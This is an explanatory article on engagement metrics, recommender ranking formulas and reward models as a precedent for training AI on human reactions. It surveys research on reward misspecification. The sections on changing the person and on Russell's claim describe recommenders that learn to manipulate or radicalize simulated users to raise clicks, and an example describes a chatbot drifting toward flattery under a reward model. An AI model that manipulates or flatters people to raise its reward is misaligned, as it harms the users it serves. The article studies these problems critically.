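# Engagement metrics as a precedent for rewarding AI with human reactions

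## What are engagement metrics, and how does a human reaction become a reward?

An engagement metric measures what people do with a product, such as how often they click, how long they watch, whether they reply, and whether they come back next week. Companies first used these metrics to see how a website was doing. The metrics became targets with recommender systems, the programs that pick which posts, videos or goods a person sees. A recommender system predicts how someone will react to each item it could show and puts the items with the best predicted reactions at the top.

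In machine learning, a reward is the number that a system is trained to maximize. It can come from a click, a thumbs-up under a chatbot's answer or, in laboratory work, a smile or a change in brain activity. Feeds and video sites have used such rewards for well over a decade and on billions of people, so they offer by far the longest record of machines learning from human reactions. How well that record applies to agents that learn from faces and brain signals depends partly on how similarly the two kinds of system work.

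All these rewards are proxies, measurable quantities that engineers optimize in place of what they actually want. A video site's engineers might want satisfied viewers or advertising revenue.

### What each metric records

Implicit feedback is a reaction that a person did not intend as an evaluation, such as watching a cooking video to the end, but from which a system infers approval or disapproval. Explicit feedback is an evaluation a person gives on purpose, such as a star rating, a vote or a survey answer. Engineers mostly prefer implicit feedback because explicit feedback is so scarce. Covington and Adams (2016) report in *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* that YouTube already had thumbs-up buttons and surveys but trained on what people watched, because viewing histories were larger by orders of magnitude and covered obscure videos that hardly anyone rates.

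A click shows that a title, a picture or a position on the page attracted someone who had not yet seen the content. Kim, Awadallah and colleagues (2014), in *Modeling Dwell Time to Predict Click-level Satisfaction*, studied clicks on search results, which correlate with satisfaction but also reflect position bias (people click what is near the top) and caption bias (people click what has an appealing snippet).

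Dwell time is how long a person stays on a page after clicking through to it. Search engineers had a rule of thumb that a click counted as satisfied only if the person stayed at least 30 seconds. Kim and colleagues describe two searches where the rule failed. A person who searched for "abdominal aortic aneurysm" spent 55 seconds on a page that was hard to read and left dissatisfied. Another, who wanted to know what to serve with chicken parm, was satisfied after 19 seconds. A long stay can mean interest or struggle, and the right threshold depends on the topic and the difficulty of the text. In a scrolling feed there may be no click, and dwell time is then how long a post stays on the screen.

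Watch time is the equivalent for video, measured in minutes played. It is harder to fake than a click, since a misleading thumbnail adds only the few seconds before the viewer gives up. But minutes still count when the viewer has fallen asleep, and a two-minute video that fully answers a question scores lower than a rambling twenty-minute one.

Retention is the share of users who are still active after a given period, such as four weeks. Unlike the other behavioral measures, it describes the product as a whole, because it is hard to tell which of several thousand posts brought a person back. Companies therefore measure changes in retention with A/B tests, live experiments that randomly assign users to two versions of a product and compare their behavior. These tests take weeks, so companies usually train the system on faster signals, such as clicks and minutes spent, and use retention to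 help decide which trained version to keep.

A satisfaction survey records stated preferences, meaning what people say they want rather than what their behavior suggests. Few people answer, and those who do may differ from those who don't. To rank every item for every user, a platform has to train a model to predict how everyone else would have answered.

### From clicks to minutes to surveys

In 2012, YouTube changed its target from views to watch time. In a post for video makers dated 6 September, YouTube (2012) explained that its search and suggestion features had targeted views, which rewarded videos for attracting clicks more than for keeping viewers engaged. It gave "cleavage thumbnails" as an example. The post also presented the change as a way to grow. Viewers watched more than 4 billion hours a month on YouTube, but the average household spent several hours a day in front of a television,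 and YouTube wanted more of that time. When YouTube extended the change to search, it summarized the experimental results as "less clicking, more watching".

News sites made a similar change. In 2014, a Yahoo team published work on dwell time as a target for recommending articles, and the marketing research service WARC reported the findings. Readers stayed longer on desktop computers than on phones or tablets, longer on longer articles (up to about 1,000 words), and longest on politics and science. Using raw dwell time would therefore have favored long political pieces read on desktop computers, whether or not readers liked them better. Yahoo normalized the times, removing differences that came from the setting before comparing them. Recommendation models trained on normalized dwell time performed better than models trained on clicks.

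Covington and Adams describe how YouTube's ranking model uses a target of this kind. The model estimates the expected viewing time, in seconds, from showing a given thumbnail to a given person. It uses a modified version of logistic regression, the standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome.

Take N showings of a thumbnail that look alike to the model. Suppose k of them led to a click, and the people who clicked watched for T₁, T₂, … Tₖ seconds. Ordinary logistic regression counts each showing once, so the odds it learns are clicks over non-clicks, k / (N − k). The YouTube version gives each clicked showing a weight equal to its watch time and each unclicked showing a weight of one, as the summary *deep neural networks for youtube recommendations* sets out. A weight of 200 has the same effect as 200 copies of that showing in the data. The learned odds therefore become

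odds = (T₁ + T₂ + … + Tₖ) / (N − k)

The expected watch time per showing is the same total divided by N rather than N − k. The odds therefore equal the expected watch time divided by (1 − k/N), and the two are nearly equal when few showings lead to a click.

In an invented example, a documentary gets 50 clicks from 1,000 showings, and those who click watch for an average of 200 seconds. That is 10,000 seconds in total, or 10 per showing, and the odds are close to that, at 10,000/950, or about 10.5. A teaser with a lurid thumbnail gets 100 clicks, but those who click watch for an average of only 30 seconds. That is 3 seconds per showing, with odds of 3,000/900, or about 3.3. A ranker that maximizes clicks would put the teaser first because it gets twice as many, while one that uses these odds would put the documentary first by a ratio of about three to one. If half of all viewers clicked a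 video, the odds would be double the true watch time per showing, but click rates on a page of suggestions are usually far lower. Logistic regression computes the logarithm of the odds, so the live system only has to apply the exponential function to its output, a step that *Deep Neural Networks for Youtube Recommendations (Paper Summary)* (2017) also notes.

By 2019, people inside and outside YouTube were saying that its use of watch time had rewarded outlandish and offensive videos, Fortune (2019) reported. The company was working on a replacement called "quality watch time" but had not settled how it would work. As part of its response, YouTube was by 2021 asking some viewers to rate videos from one to five stars. It counted only viewing rated four or five stars as "valued watch time", and it trained a model to predict the ratings of people who never saw a survey. YouTube still used clicks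 and watch time alongside the ratings, which for most viewers were predicted from their behavior.

### The ranking score

A platform that tracks many reactions needs a way to combine them. The usual one is a weighted sum. For each post and each viewer, a model predicts the probability of every reaction on a list, and the ranker multiplies each probability by a weight that the company has chosen and adds up the results:

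score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃ + …

Suppose a like has weight 1 and a reply has weight 10. Post A has a 0.10 chance of a like from this viewer and a 0.01 chance of a reply, so it scores 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.20. Post B has a 0.04 chance of a like and a 0.03 chance of a reply, so it scores 0.04 + 0.30 = 0.34 and ranks first. It would stay first at any reply weight above 3, but a weight below 3 would put Post A first, even with the same viewer and posts. Facebook's 2018 formula had this form and gave comments and emoji reactions several times the weight of a like.

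X, formerly Twitter, offers the best view of a current formula. It is the only major social network that publishes parts of its recommendation code, as Engadget noted in *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026). The researchers in that article were unimpressed by the January 2026 release, which omitted the weights. A May release, xAI's *x algorithm* (2026), described a single transformer (the type of neural network behind chatbots) that ranks all posts. The weights were released on 13 August. Antipov (2026) gives the fullest list of them in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times a like"). *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, by Mick, an X user who read the code with the help of the AI model Claude, covers the changes up to a release shortly after 24 November.

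| Predicted action | August 2026 | After 24 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.708 |
| Follow the author | 4 | 4 |
| Send by direct message | 5 | 5 |
| Copy the link | 20 | 20 |
| Block the author | −31.2 | −31.2 |
| Tap "not interested" | −43.2 | −55.72 |
| Mute the author | −58.8 | −58.8 |
| Report the post | −234 | −234 |

In August a repost had weight 1 and a reply had weight 5, ten times the weight of a like, as in the invented example. Within days of the release, *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies* (Hutchinson, 2026) presented the figures as a guide to what people should post. The gap between likes and replies had been wider in Twitter's 2023 code, which gave a reply 27 times the weight of a like, according to *How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works*.

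The weights multiply predicted probabilities for one viewer, not the actual counts of likes and reports. A report is on average more than a thousand times less probable than a like, so it needs a very large negative weight to have any influence. If a viewer has a 2 percent chance of liking a post and a 0.002 percent chance of reporting it, the predicted like adds 0.01 to the August score and the predicted report subtracts less than half of that. Some readers took the weights to mean that one report cancels 468 likes, and X's developers added a note the next day to correct this, as Antipov recounts.

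A system can also predict a reaction without rewarding it. Mick found that bookmarks earned zero points, and that the formula included a score for finishing a video but gave it a weight of zero. X has also begun to label posts that solicit replies, and says a labeled post gets no credit for predicted replies. The last switch for that rule is missing from the public code, so Mick could only infer that the rule was active.

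The sum alone does not determine the order of posts. X's August configuration multiplied the scores of posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow by 0.75, cut the score of each further post by the same author, and then rearranged adjacent posts that were too similar. The weights also change, so anyone who quotes one should give its date. The penalty for "not interested" rose four times between August and the end of November. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *twitter showed us its algorithm what does it tell us* had noted of the 2023 code that platforms adjust such weights frequently, and that Twitter's published file had already changed once by the time the analysis appeared.

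### The loop

Any system trained on human reactions goes through the same cycle. The system acts, and a person reacts. A measuring instrument, usually combined with a predictive model, turns the reaction into a number called the reward. An update then makes the system more likely to take actions like those that earned high rewards, and the cycle repeats.

In a feed, the action is the choice and order of posts. The reaction is a reply, a like or a few seconds' pause, and the weights set how much each one counts. The update is partly automatic, as the prediction model retrains on new logs, and partly manual, as engineers try new weights in A/B tests and keep those that do well. Much of this is prediction followed by sorting, so the program doesn't have to learn by trial and error the way a game-playing program does. The effect on the feed is still much the same, because posts that resemble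 those with many replies move up. People who write posts also adapt to the ranking, whether or not the weights are published.

A chatbot needs one more part. During training it writes huge numbers of new answers that no person has ever seen, so there are no reactions to them. Developers fill the gap with a reward model, a model trained to predict a human reaction or judgment, whose prediction then serves as the reward. They first collect answers that real users did react to, and fit the reward model to guess from the prompt and the answer how likely a thumbs-up was. (Meta has done this with heart reactions.) Then the chatbot writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and the update makes high-scoring kinds of answer more probable. The quantity that training maximizes is commonly

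R(x, y) − β × KL

where R is the reward model's score for answer y to prompt x. The second term is the KL penalty. KL measures how far the chatbot's behavior has moved from where it started, and β sets the price of moving.

Suppose a user asks about a business plan, and the reward model predicts a 0.62 chance of a thumbs-up for a flattering answer and 0.55 for a critical one. Training shifts the chatbot toward flattery, even though no user asked for it, until the KL penalty outweighs the gain. The prediction model in a feed does a similar job, since it also uses a predicted reaction in place of a real one.

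A camera pointed at someone's face can measure their reaction to a robot, as can an EEG cap, which records brain activity through electrodes on the scalp. Researchers have trained agents on smiles and frowns, and on the error-related potential, a brief EEG signal that appears when a person notices a mistake. For example, when a robot reaches for the wrong object and the person watching notices, a classifier detects the signal in the recording and the robot receives a reward of −1.

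A classifier's purely random mistakes do limited harm. Suppose the robot gets a reward of −1 whenever the classifier reports an error, and the classifier does so after 80 percent of wrong moves and 20 percent of right ones. The average reward is then −0.8 for a wrong move and −0.2 for a right one, so the robot still learns to avoid errors, only more slowly. Mistakes that correlate with something in the situation are worse. If the person also frowns whenever the robot moves into the sunlight, the robot learns to avoid sunlight. Position bias in search clicks causes the same problem, because clicks partly reflect where a result appeared on the page, and a system that takes them at face value learns the effect of position.

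### In what sense the reactions are unintended

Most of the acts that feed this loop, such as clicks and replies, are deliberate, but the system treats them as evaluations that people didn't intend. Someone who replies to a post with "this is false, take it down" wants less of it, yet a formula that rewards the probability of a reply counts that response the same as a thank-you. A like is closer to an evaluation, but people often give one to a friend as a courtesy, without thinking about how a ranking program will use it.

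Explicit feedback only partly closes the gap. A person who gives a chatbot's answer a thumbs-up is deliberately evaluating it, but the thumbs-up usually means only that the answer pleased that person on that occasion. Training may use it to change how the chatbot answers everyone.

Facial expressions and brain signals are among the reactions people control least. People can fake or suppress a smile, within limits. An error-related potential is involuntary, and the person may not know that it happened or that a machine received a reward of −1 because of it. A user who objects to a feed can stop clicking, but a person wearing an EEG cap has no comparable way to withhold the signal except to take the cap off.

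The signal in X's table closest to an instruction is "not interested", which a user sends to the feed as a comment on the feed itself. The Knight First Amendment Institute welcomed the high weight the 2023 code gave to such negative feedback because it lets people improve their feeds with a little effort, but thought more explicit and intuitive controls would be far better.

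## Why can maximizing a reaction leave people worse off?

A system that learns from human reactions can leave people worse off in four ways, none of which requires anyone to intend harm. It can pick items that draw a reaction for reasons other than their value. It can favor what people do on impulse over what they would choose on reflection. It can change people so that they react more. And the people who make the items can adapt their work to the metric. These mechanisms often work together, but they rest on different assumptions, and some are supported by much better evidence than others.

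### Selecting for the wrong part of a reaction

Suppose the strength of a person's reaction to an item is R = V + A, where V is the item's value to the person and A is arousal, meaning whatever else makes the person react, such as outrage, suspense or a lurid picture. Both are measured relative to the average item, so a randomly chosen item has an expected V of zero. Suppose also that V and A are independent and follow normal distributions (bell curves), with a standard deviation of 1 for V and 2 for A. A ranker that uses only R picks the item with the highest R out of 1,000.

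The variances of independent quantities add up, so R has a variance of 1 + 4 = 5 and a standard deviation of about 2.24. The highest of 1,000 normal draws is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the top-ranked item has an expected R of about 7.2. V contributes one fifth of the variance and therefore one fifth of that expected reaction, or 1.45, while arousal contributes the other 5.8. The person still does better than with a random item, but ranking by V directly would have given them an item with an expected V of 3.24.

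If value and arousal instead have a correlation of −0.6, their covariance is −0.6 × 1 × 2 = −1.2, the variance of R falls to 1 + 4 − 2.4 = 2.6, and the winner's expected R is about 5.2. The winner's expected value is about −0.4, which is worse than a random pick. Enlarging the pool to a million items lowers the expected value further, to about −0.6, whereas in the independent case it would have risen to about 2.2.

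The general formula for the expected value of an item with reaction r is

E[V | R = r] = r × (var(V) + cov(V, A)) / var(R)

A variance is always positive, so the sign depends on the bracket. Selecting for a high R lowers value when cov(V, A) is below −var(V). This means the correlation between value and arousal must be below minus the standard deviation of V divided by that of A. The threshold is −0.5 in this example, so a mild conflict between value and arousal isn't enough to do harm. Harm is possible only when the unwanted part of the metric, here arousal, varies more from item to item than value does, because a correlation can't go below −1.

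Real feeds probably cross the threshold for some topics and not others. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* reports a randomized experiment on Twitter in which users did not prefer the political tweets that the engagement ranking chose for them.

The example is a case of Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart and usually worded as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". That wording is too sweeping, because in the independent case above the measure still works, though inefficiently. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure too far is useless for the true goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. They prove that which form applies depends on how often the discrepancy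 between goal and measure takes extreme values, known as the tail of the discrepancy. If a few items draw enormous reactions for reasons unrelated to their value, those items fill the top of the ranking, and harder selection mostly finds more of them.

How value and arousal depend on each other matters at least as much as how extreme arousal gets. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) analyzes a case in which the discrepancy between the measure and the goal tends to be large where the goal is small. Optimizing the measure then drives the goal to zero while the discrepancy grows without limit. A thinner tail speeds up this decline, the opposite of what the tail alone would suggest.

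### Impulse and considered preference

People are often of two minds about an item, though the discussion so far has treated each item as having a single value to a person. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a platform to a party host who refills a bowl of potato chips after seeing that a guest has emptied it. The guest may love chips, or may be hoping that someone will take the bowl away. The paper's model assumes that the platform's only goal is to make its users happy, so any harm comes from misreading their behavior, not from pursuing advertising money.

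In the model, a user scrolls through a stream of items, and two decision-makers share control. System 1 is impulsive. System 2 looks ahead, and the model treats its preferences as the person's real ones. A session works as follows:

- Each item is worth v̄ to system 2 on average, for as long as system 2 has any interest in the session. Each item also costs W, the value of what the person could be doing elsewhere.
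- After each item, system 2 stays interested with probability q, which the authors call the span of the content. Once the interest is gone, further items are worth nothing and still cost W.
- Each item has a probability p of hooking system 1, in which case the person moves on to the next item without deciding anything. The authors call p moreishness. System 2 can end the session only after an item that fails to hook system 1.
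- System 2 foresees all this before opening the app, and stays away if the expected total is negative.

A session therefore has a wanted part followed by an unwanted one. The wanted part lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, each with a net worth of v̄ − W. The unwanted part lasts p/(1 − p) items, each of which loses W. This gives

expected welfare = (v̄ − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

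The unwanted items reduce welfare but lengthen the session. As an invented example, suppose v̄ = 3, W = 1 and q = 0.5, and the platform varies only its content's moreishness.

| Moreishness p | Items per session | Welfare per session |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 0 |
| above 0.8 | 0 (the user quits) | 0 |

A platform that tunes for session length would raise p to 0.8. Sessions would triple along the way, while the user's gain would fall from 4 to zero. If the platform raised p slightly further, the user would quit "cold turkey", which would surprise anyone who had taken the longer sessions as a sign of satisfaction. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness varies, the setting with the longest sessions always leaves the user with exactly zero welfare.

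Users can also be better off when sessions get longer. If the platform kept p at zero and raised q from 0.5 to 0.8, sessions would again grow to five items, but the user's gain would rise to 10. The platform would log five items per session in both cases, so it could not tell from session length alone whether a user gains 10 or 1.

Moreishness and value often go together, because content that hooks people may also be more enjoyable. Suppose value rises with moreishness, so that v̄ = 3 + 2p. Welfare then rises from 4 to a peak of 5 at p = 0.5, before falling to zero near p = 0.88, where sessions average between nine and ten items. A company that surveyed users while welfare was still rising could find that engagement and satisfaction increase together, and wrongly conclude that they always will.

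Kleinberg and colleagues show that if the content with the longest sessions differs from the content that is best for the user, the engaging content must be more moreish (it creates a stronger impulse to continue), or have a longer span and a lower value per item, or both. An example of the second case is a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough. Viewers can keep watching the series without any impulse to do so, because it hasn't yet answered their question.

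Conversely, engagement is a good guide when no available content is very moreish and all of it has roughly equal value. If p is at most 0.05, values are within 0.1 of 3, and sessions last two items at the best setting, the paper's bound implies that maximizing engagement reduces the user's gain of around 4 by at most about 0.56. A platform in that position can safely rely on engagement data, but it can't observe p, q or v̄, so it doesn't know whether it is in that position. The number of people who open the app is a useful clue, since longer sessions among fewer users suggest that the remaining sessions have become more moreish.

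The model simplifies by assuming that users never change and that items are independent draws from a fixed distribution. It also treats system 2's judgment as the final measure of what is good for the person. This choice is as much philosophical as psychological, since people can judge their own amusements too harshly. Field experiments on self-control have tried to estimate how much real screen time is unwanted.

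### Changing the person

A recommender can also raise its score by changing the tastes it is supposed to serve. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, consider a system judged by how accurately it predicts clicks. It can improve by predicting better or by making its users easier to predict. They use the term auto-induced distributional shift for any change an algorithm causes in its own input data. A news service, for example, could change who its readers are, as when inflammatory articles drive moderates away, or what a given reader finds interesting. Such shifts can be welcome, as when a collision alarm changes the data it receives by making collisions rarer.

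An incentive can exist without an algorithm ever learning to act on it. One common way to prevent that learning is to make the algorithm myopic, so that training scores each choice only by its immediate result. Krueger and colleagues tested how well this works with a simple game in which an agent either cooperates or defects each round. Cooperating loses the agent half a point now but adds a full point to the next round's reward, so an agent that ignores the future should defect, and myopic agents trained in the ordinary way did. The experimenters then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. Many of the agents now cooperated, although each still learned only from immediate rewards. Learners that happened to cooperate had higher scores when the replacements were made, so they were copied. One standard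 algorithm, Q-learning, learned to cooperate steadily in three runs out of five even without population-based training.

They then built a toy news recommender in which seeing an article raises a reader's interest in its topic, and readers return more often if the top article suits them. Population-based training made the recommender more accurate, but also made readers' interests drift faster and further. The authors stress that they built the drift into the environment. The experiment shows that changing the training procedure can increase the drift even when the goal stays the same. Companies that run A/B tests for weeks and keep the version with the best retention apply a similar outer layer of selection, even if the recommender itself only predicts the next click.

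*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) offers a more general theory. Standard methods model a person's preferences as one fixed reward function, but here the function depends on the person's current state of mind, which the system's actions can alter. In the main example, a recommender can turn a user named Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Bob initially rates the first push toward conspiracy theories at −100, but once converted, he rates each further push at +100. The sum of his ratings is therefore −100 after one step, zero after two and +100 after three. A system that maximizes this sum will leave Bob alone if it plans only one step ahead, but will convert him, over his original objection, if it plans three or more steps ahead.

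They prove a general version for cases with two possible states of mind and an irreversible change from one to the other. If the average reward attainable after the change is even slightly higher than the best attainable without it, a system with a long enough horizon will bring the change about, because the later gains eventually exceed any reward lost at the start.

Short horizons carry risks too. Clickbait wins the next click but erodes the user's trust, so a system that plans one step ahead will always choose it. A system with a longer horizon may not, because it also accounts for later losses. According to Carroll and colleagues, avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. But a longer horizon also gives the system time for slower kinds of influence, and more time for influence that lowers reward at first to raise it later. A company that lengthens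 the horizon to get rid of clickbait may therefore give its recommender an incentive to change its users.

It is also unclear whether a person's earlier or later self should judge the result. The converted Bob is satisfied with his feed, but most people would side with the original Bob. If the same mathematics described a tutor who gets a reluctant pupil interested in a subject, many would side with the later self. Basing the reward only on the person's initial preferences doesn't solve the problem either. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. A system that followed his initial wish would make him a poet and keep him miserable. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding which preferences to serve, and find that each either permits influence that looks undesirable or is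 so cautious that doing nothing is often the only acceptable policy.

### Russell's claim about click maximizers

The best-known version of this argument comes from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who co-wrote both papers by Carroll's group in this section. Russell holds that social media algorithms already change people in ways that make them easier to predict. On a World Economic Forum podcast, he said that the way to maximize clicks is to send people "a chain of content that turns them into somebody else", someone more likely to click on whatever comes next. Such an algorithm represents a person only as a history of clicks, and it learns which sequences of items lead to more clicks. Russell has suggested that people with extreme political views are easier to predict, so the algorithm would radicalize people without having any political aim.

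On the podcast, he acknowledged that the companies hold the decisive data and that outsiders' analyses are "suggestive" but "not conclusive". He said the finding that algorithms have learned to manipulate people came from mathematical models that he and his colleagues had built.

Simulations show that a learning algorithm will find this strategy if it is available. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, trained a recommender to make 30 political recommendations in a row to each of five kinds of simulated user, choosing among a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing source. Drawing on research that exposure to the other side can deepen polarization, they made users more likely to click on their own side's articles after seeing the opposing side's. With left-wing users, the trained recommender identified their leanings in roughly the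 first quarter of the session. In the second quarter it showed them mostly right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked on, and afterwards it showed them left-wing ones, which they now clicked on more often. It exploited every kind of user except the centrist.

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, compared recommenders with short and long horizons. Their simulated users chose less randomly when they had certain tastes, so a recommender could get more engagement by shifting users toward those tastes. The long-horizon recommender scored 7.49 on engagement, and the short-horizon one scored 5.71. When the researchers scored the same choices by the users' original tastes, the long-horizon recommender got −0.08 and the short-horizon one got 1.99. The short-horizon recommender also shifted users' tastes, but less.

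In both studies, the researchers set up the users so that a system could influence them and earn more reward by doing so. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues note that they chose a setting in which a long-horizon system would act on this incentive, and that nobody had yet measured how much preference manipulation happens in practice. Kasirzadeh and Evans distinguish between having the incentive and acting on it. They call tampering "learnable" if influencing the user would raise the reward, and say that a system "exploits" it only if its recommendations differ from those it would have learned if users were immune to influence. Exploitation is very hard to check from outside because nobody can observe these immune users.

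There is little data on real people. *Ensuring Ethical AI* reports on more than 50,000 Amazon users and finds that it became harder over time for them to change their preferences, according to a measure called Barrier-to-Exit. The way the measure is calculated biases the sample, so the result may not hold for Amazon's customers in general. Even if it does, it would not show that the recommender had learned to make preferences harder to change, since a system that gives more weight to a longer history could produce the same pattern.

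Skeptics argue that making a person more predictable is difficult, and that the gain would be small and slow compared with the gain from showing people what they already like, so the training signal for manipulation may be too weak to distinguish from noise. They add that much of what looks like changed preferences may be new information. Someone who discovers a woodworking channel and then watches every episode has the same tastes as before but a better idea of how to satisfy them. Preferences can also shift as a side effect of good predictions, even if training did not favor the algorithm's strategy for that reason. A radicalized viewer is no better off if the shift was a side effect, but an engineer who wants to predict what a stronger algorithm will do needs to know whether it was.

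The most concrete objection to Russell's argument is that he describes an algorithm that maximizes clicks over the long term, and many recommenders haven't done that. YouTube's 2016 ranking model and X's formulas score each item on its own. Such systems can't give up clicks now to get more later, as the simulated recommender did when it showed left-wing users right-wing articles. The objection has weakened as YouTube, Meta and others have worked on reinforcement learning for long-term engagement, and it never applied to the selection that happens through A/B tests. The incentive to make users more predictable is well established in theory, and algorithms have learned to act on it in simulations, but no one has proven that a deployed feed has done so. Researchers have since looked for similar behavior in chatbots trained on simulated users.

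### Producers who adapt to the metric

The items also change, because people make them and want an audience. Video makers who had noticed that success depended on views created the misleading thumbnails that YouTube complained of in 2012. Russell makes the same point about the clickbait and disinformation industries, which developed to supply the algorithms with content.

The selection problem gets worse when producers adapt. In the earlier example of 1,000 items with independent value and arousal, producers might learn to provoke, doubling the standard deviation of arousal from 2 to 4. The winner's expected reaction, which the company measures, would then rise from 7.2 to about 13.4, while its expected value to users would fall from 1.45 to about 0.8. Selection would also start to cause actual harm at a weaker negative correlation between value and arousal, −0.25 instead of −0.5.

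*Clickbait vs. Quality* (2024) analyzes this as a game in which creators compete for engagement and can put effort into quality, tricks, or both. At equilibrium, where no creator gains by changing course, content with more tricks also tends to be higher quality, because a post that annoys its readers needs some substance to keep them. Data from Twitter show the same pattern. Making tricks harder to use can therefore lower the average quality of what people consume, plausibly because creators who use fewer of them have less annoyance to make up for.

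In the same analysis, ranking by engagement can leave users worse off than random recommendations, under which tricks don't lead to a higher place. It can even produce less engagement than ranking by quality, once creators have adjusted. A platform that tests a new ranking formula for a few weeks will miss most of these effects, since creators need time to learn what the formula rewards.

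## Does ranking by engagement favor provocative content?

Engagement ranking on Twitter, now X, favors provocative content. An audit found more anger and political hostility in the platform's ranked feed than in a chronological one. The evidence from other platforms is patchier. Large experiments on whether such feeds change people's beliefs, or how they feel about political opponents after closing the app, have mostly found small effects or none.

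### What Twitter's ranking added

Smitha Milli and colleagues carried out the audit in February 2023 and reported it in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. They asked 806 American users to install a browser extension, which recorded the first ten tweets that the engagement ranking had picked for each person. They also fetched the ten latest tweets from the accounts that person followed. Participants then went through all of these tweets in random order and reported what emotions the author of each tweet expressed, what they felt when reading it, whether it attacked the other political side, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it. The team had preregistered the study by publishing its hypotheses and planned analysis in advance, which left little room to search for striking results afterward.

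Earlier studies had found that angry tweets get more engagement, but that doesn't show that the algorithm favors them, since someone who follows angry accounts will see angry tweets in any order. The chronological feed shows what people see because of the accounts they follow, and the difference between it and the engagement-ranked feed is what the ranking added.

| Outcome | Ranked feed minus chronological feed, in standard deviations |
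|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger the author expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Anger the reader felt, all tweets | +0.27 |
| Anger the reader felt, political tweets | +0.37 |
| Hostility toward the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other side | −0.17 |
| Reader's wish to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader's wish to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

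The ranked feed raised every emotion the team measured in readers, anger most of all. Sadness and anxiety rose, but so did happiness, by 0.12. The team had expected the ranking to leave people happier and less angry, because they assumed that Twitter tested its algorithms for retention and that people come back to what cheers them up.

Anger was also common in the chronological feed, though. There, 52 percent of political tweets expressed anger and 38 percent expressed hostility toward the other side, compared with 62 and 46 percent in the ranked feed.

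The last two rows of the table matter most for whether engagement is a good proxy. Twitter's internal A/B tests had shown that the ranked feed made people spend more time on the platform. The ranking therefore increased use while choosing political tweets that people wanted less. It seems to have done slightly better than the chronological feed on other tweets, so the conflict between what provokes a reaction and what people value was confined to politics.

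In an exploratory analysis, Milli and colleagues re-sorted each person's roughly 20 tweets by whether the person wanted to see more like them (yes, no or "indifferent") and kept the top ten. This feed was less angry, less partisan and less hostile than the engagement feed. But almost all of the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other side, and the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common as before. A feed that followed people's stated preferences could therefore become an echo chamber. This problem largely went away when the researchers broke ties in favor of less hostile tweets. However, each person had only about 20 tweets to choose from, half of them picked for engagement, so both results are weak evidence of what a platform could do with all its tweets.

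The engagement ranking raised the share of political tweets from the other side from 11 to 16 percent and barely changed the share from the reader's own side, so it did not build an echo chamber. *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems* (Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi, 2023) seems to show the opposite. For its 51 far-left participants, Twitter amplified tweets from far-left accounts they followed by about 22 percent. The estimate for right-leaning accounts was an 11 percent reduction, but its margin of error was too wide to rule out no change. The two findings may not conflict, because the audit measured tweets from accounts that people already followed, and the ranked feed also includes tweets from accounts they don't follow.

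Milli's participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general, and they rated 20 tweets one after another, which isn't how people normally read a feed. The measured effect is also probably too small, because the chronological feed used as the baseline was already influenced by the engagement ranking. By 2023 people had spent years writing tweets to do well in that ranking and following accounts it had suggested.

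### Why replies are a poor guide

A later study of the same platform, *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), helps explain how a ranker can go wrong when most of the reactions it learns from are friendly. The researchers recruited 715 American X users in the fall of 2024 and had them fill in a standard questionnaire on 19 basic values, such as caring, tradition and security. A language model then labeled the values expressed in posts from their feeds. For posts from accounts a person followed, the researchers could see which ones the "For You" feed promoted, and therefore which values it favored.

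The researchers compared each person's ranking of the values with several other rankings, using a correlation that is 1 when two orders match exactly, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. The values in posts from the accounts people followed matched their own moderately well, with a correlation of 0.30. For the values that the algorithm amplified, the correlation was −0.15. People had chosen accounts they broadly agreed with, and the algorithm then promoted the posts from those accounts that they agreed with less.

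| Correlation with users' stated values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Posts they liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Posts they reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Posts they replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |
| Posts the algorithm amplified | −0.23 | −0.04 |

Likes and reposts were good evidence of what people valued, but replies were not. Democrats were even slightly more likely to reply to posts they valued less. Yet the platform's formula weighted replies far more heavily than likes. Epstein and colleagues suggest a loop in which Democrats reply to posts that offend them, the algorithm then shows them more of these posts, and they reply to those too.

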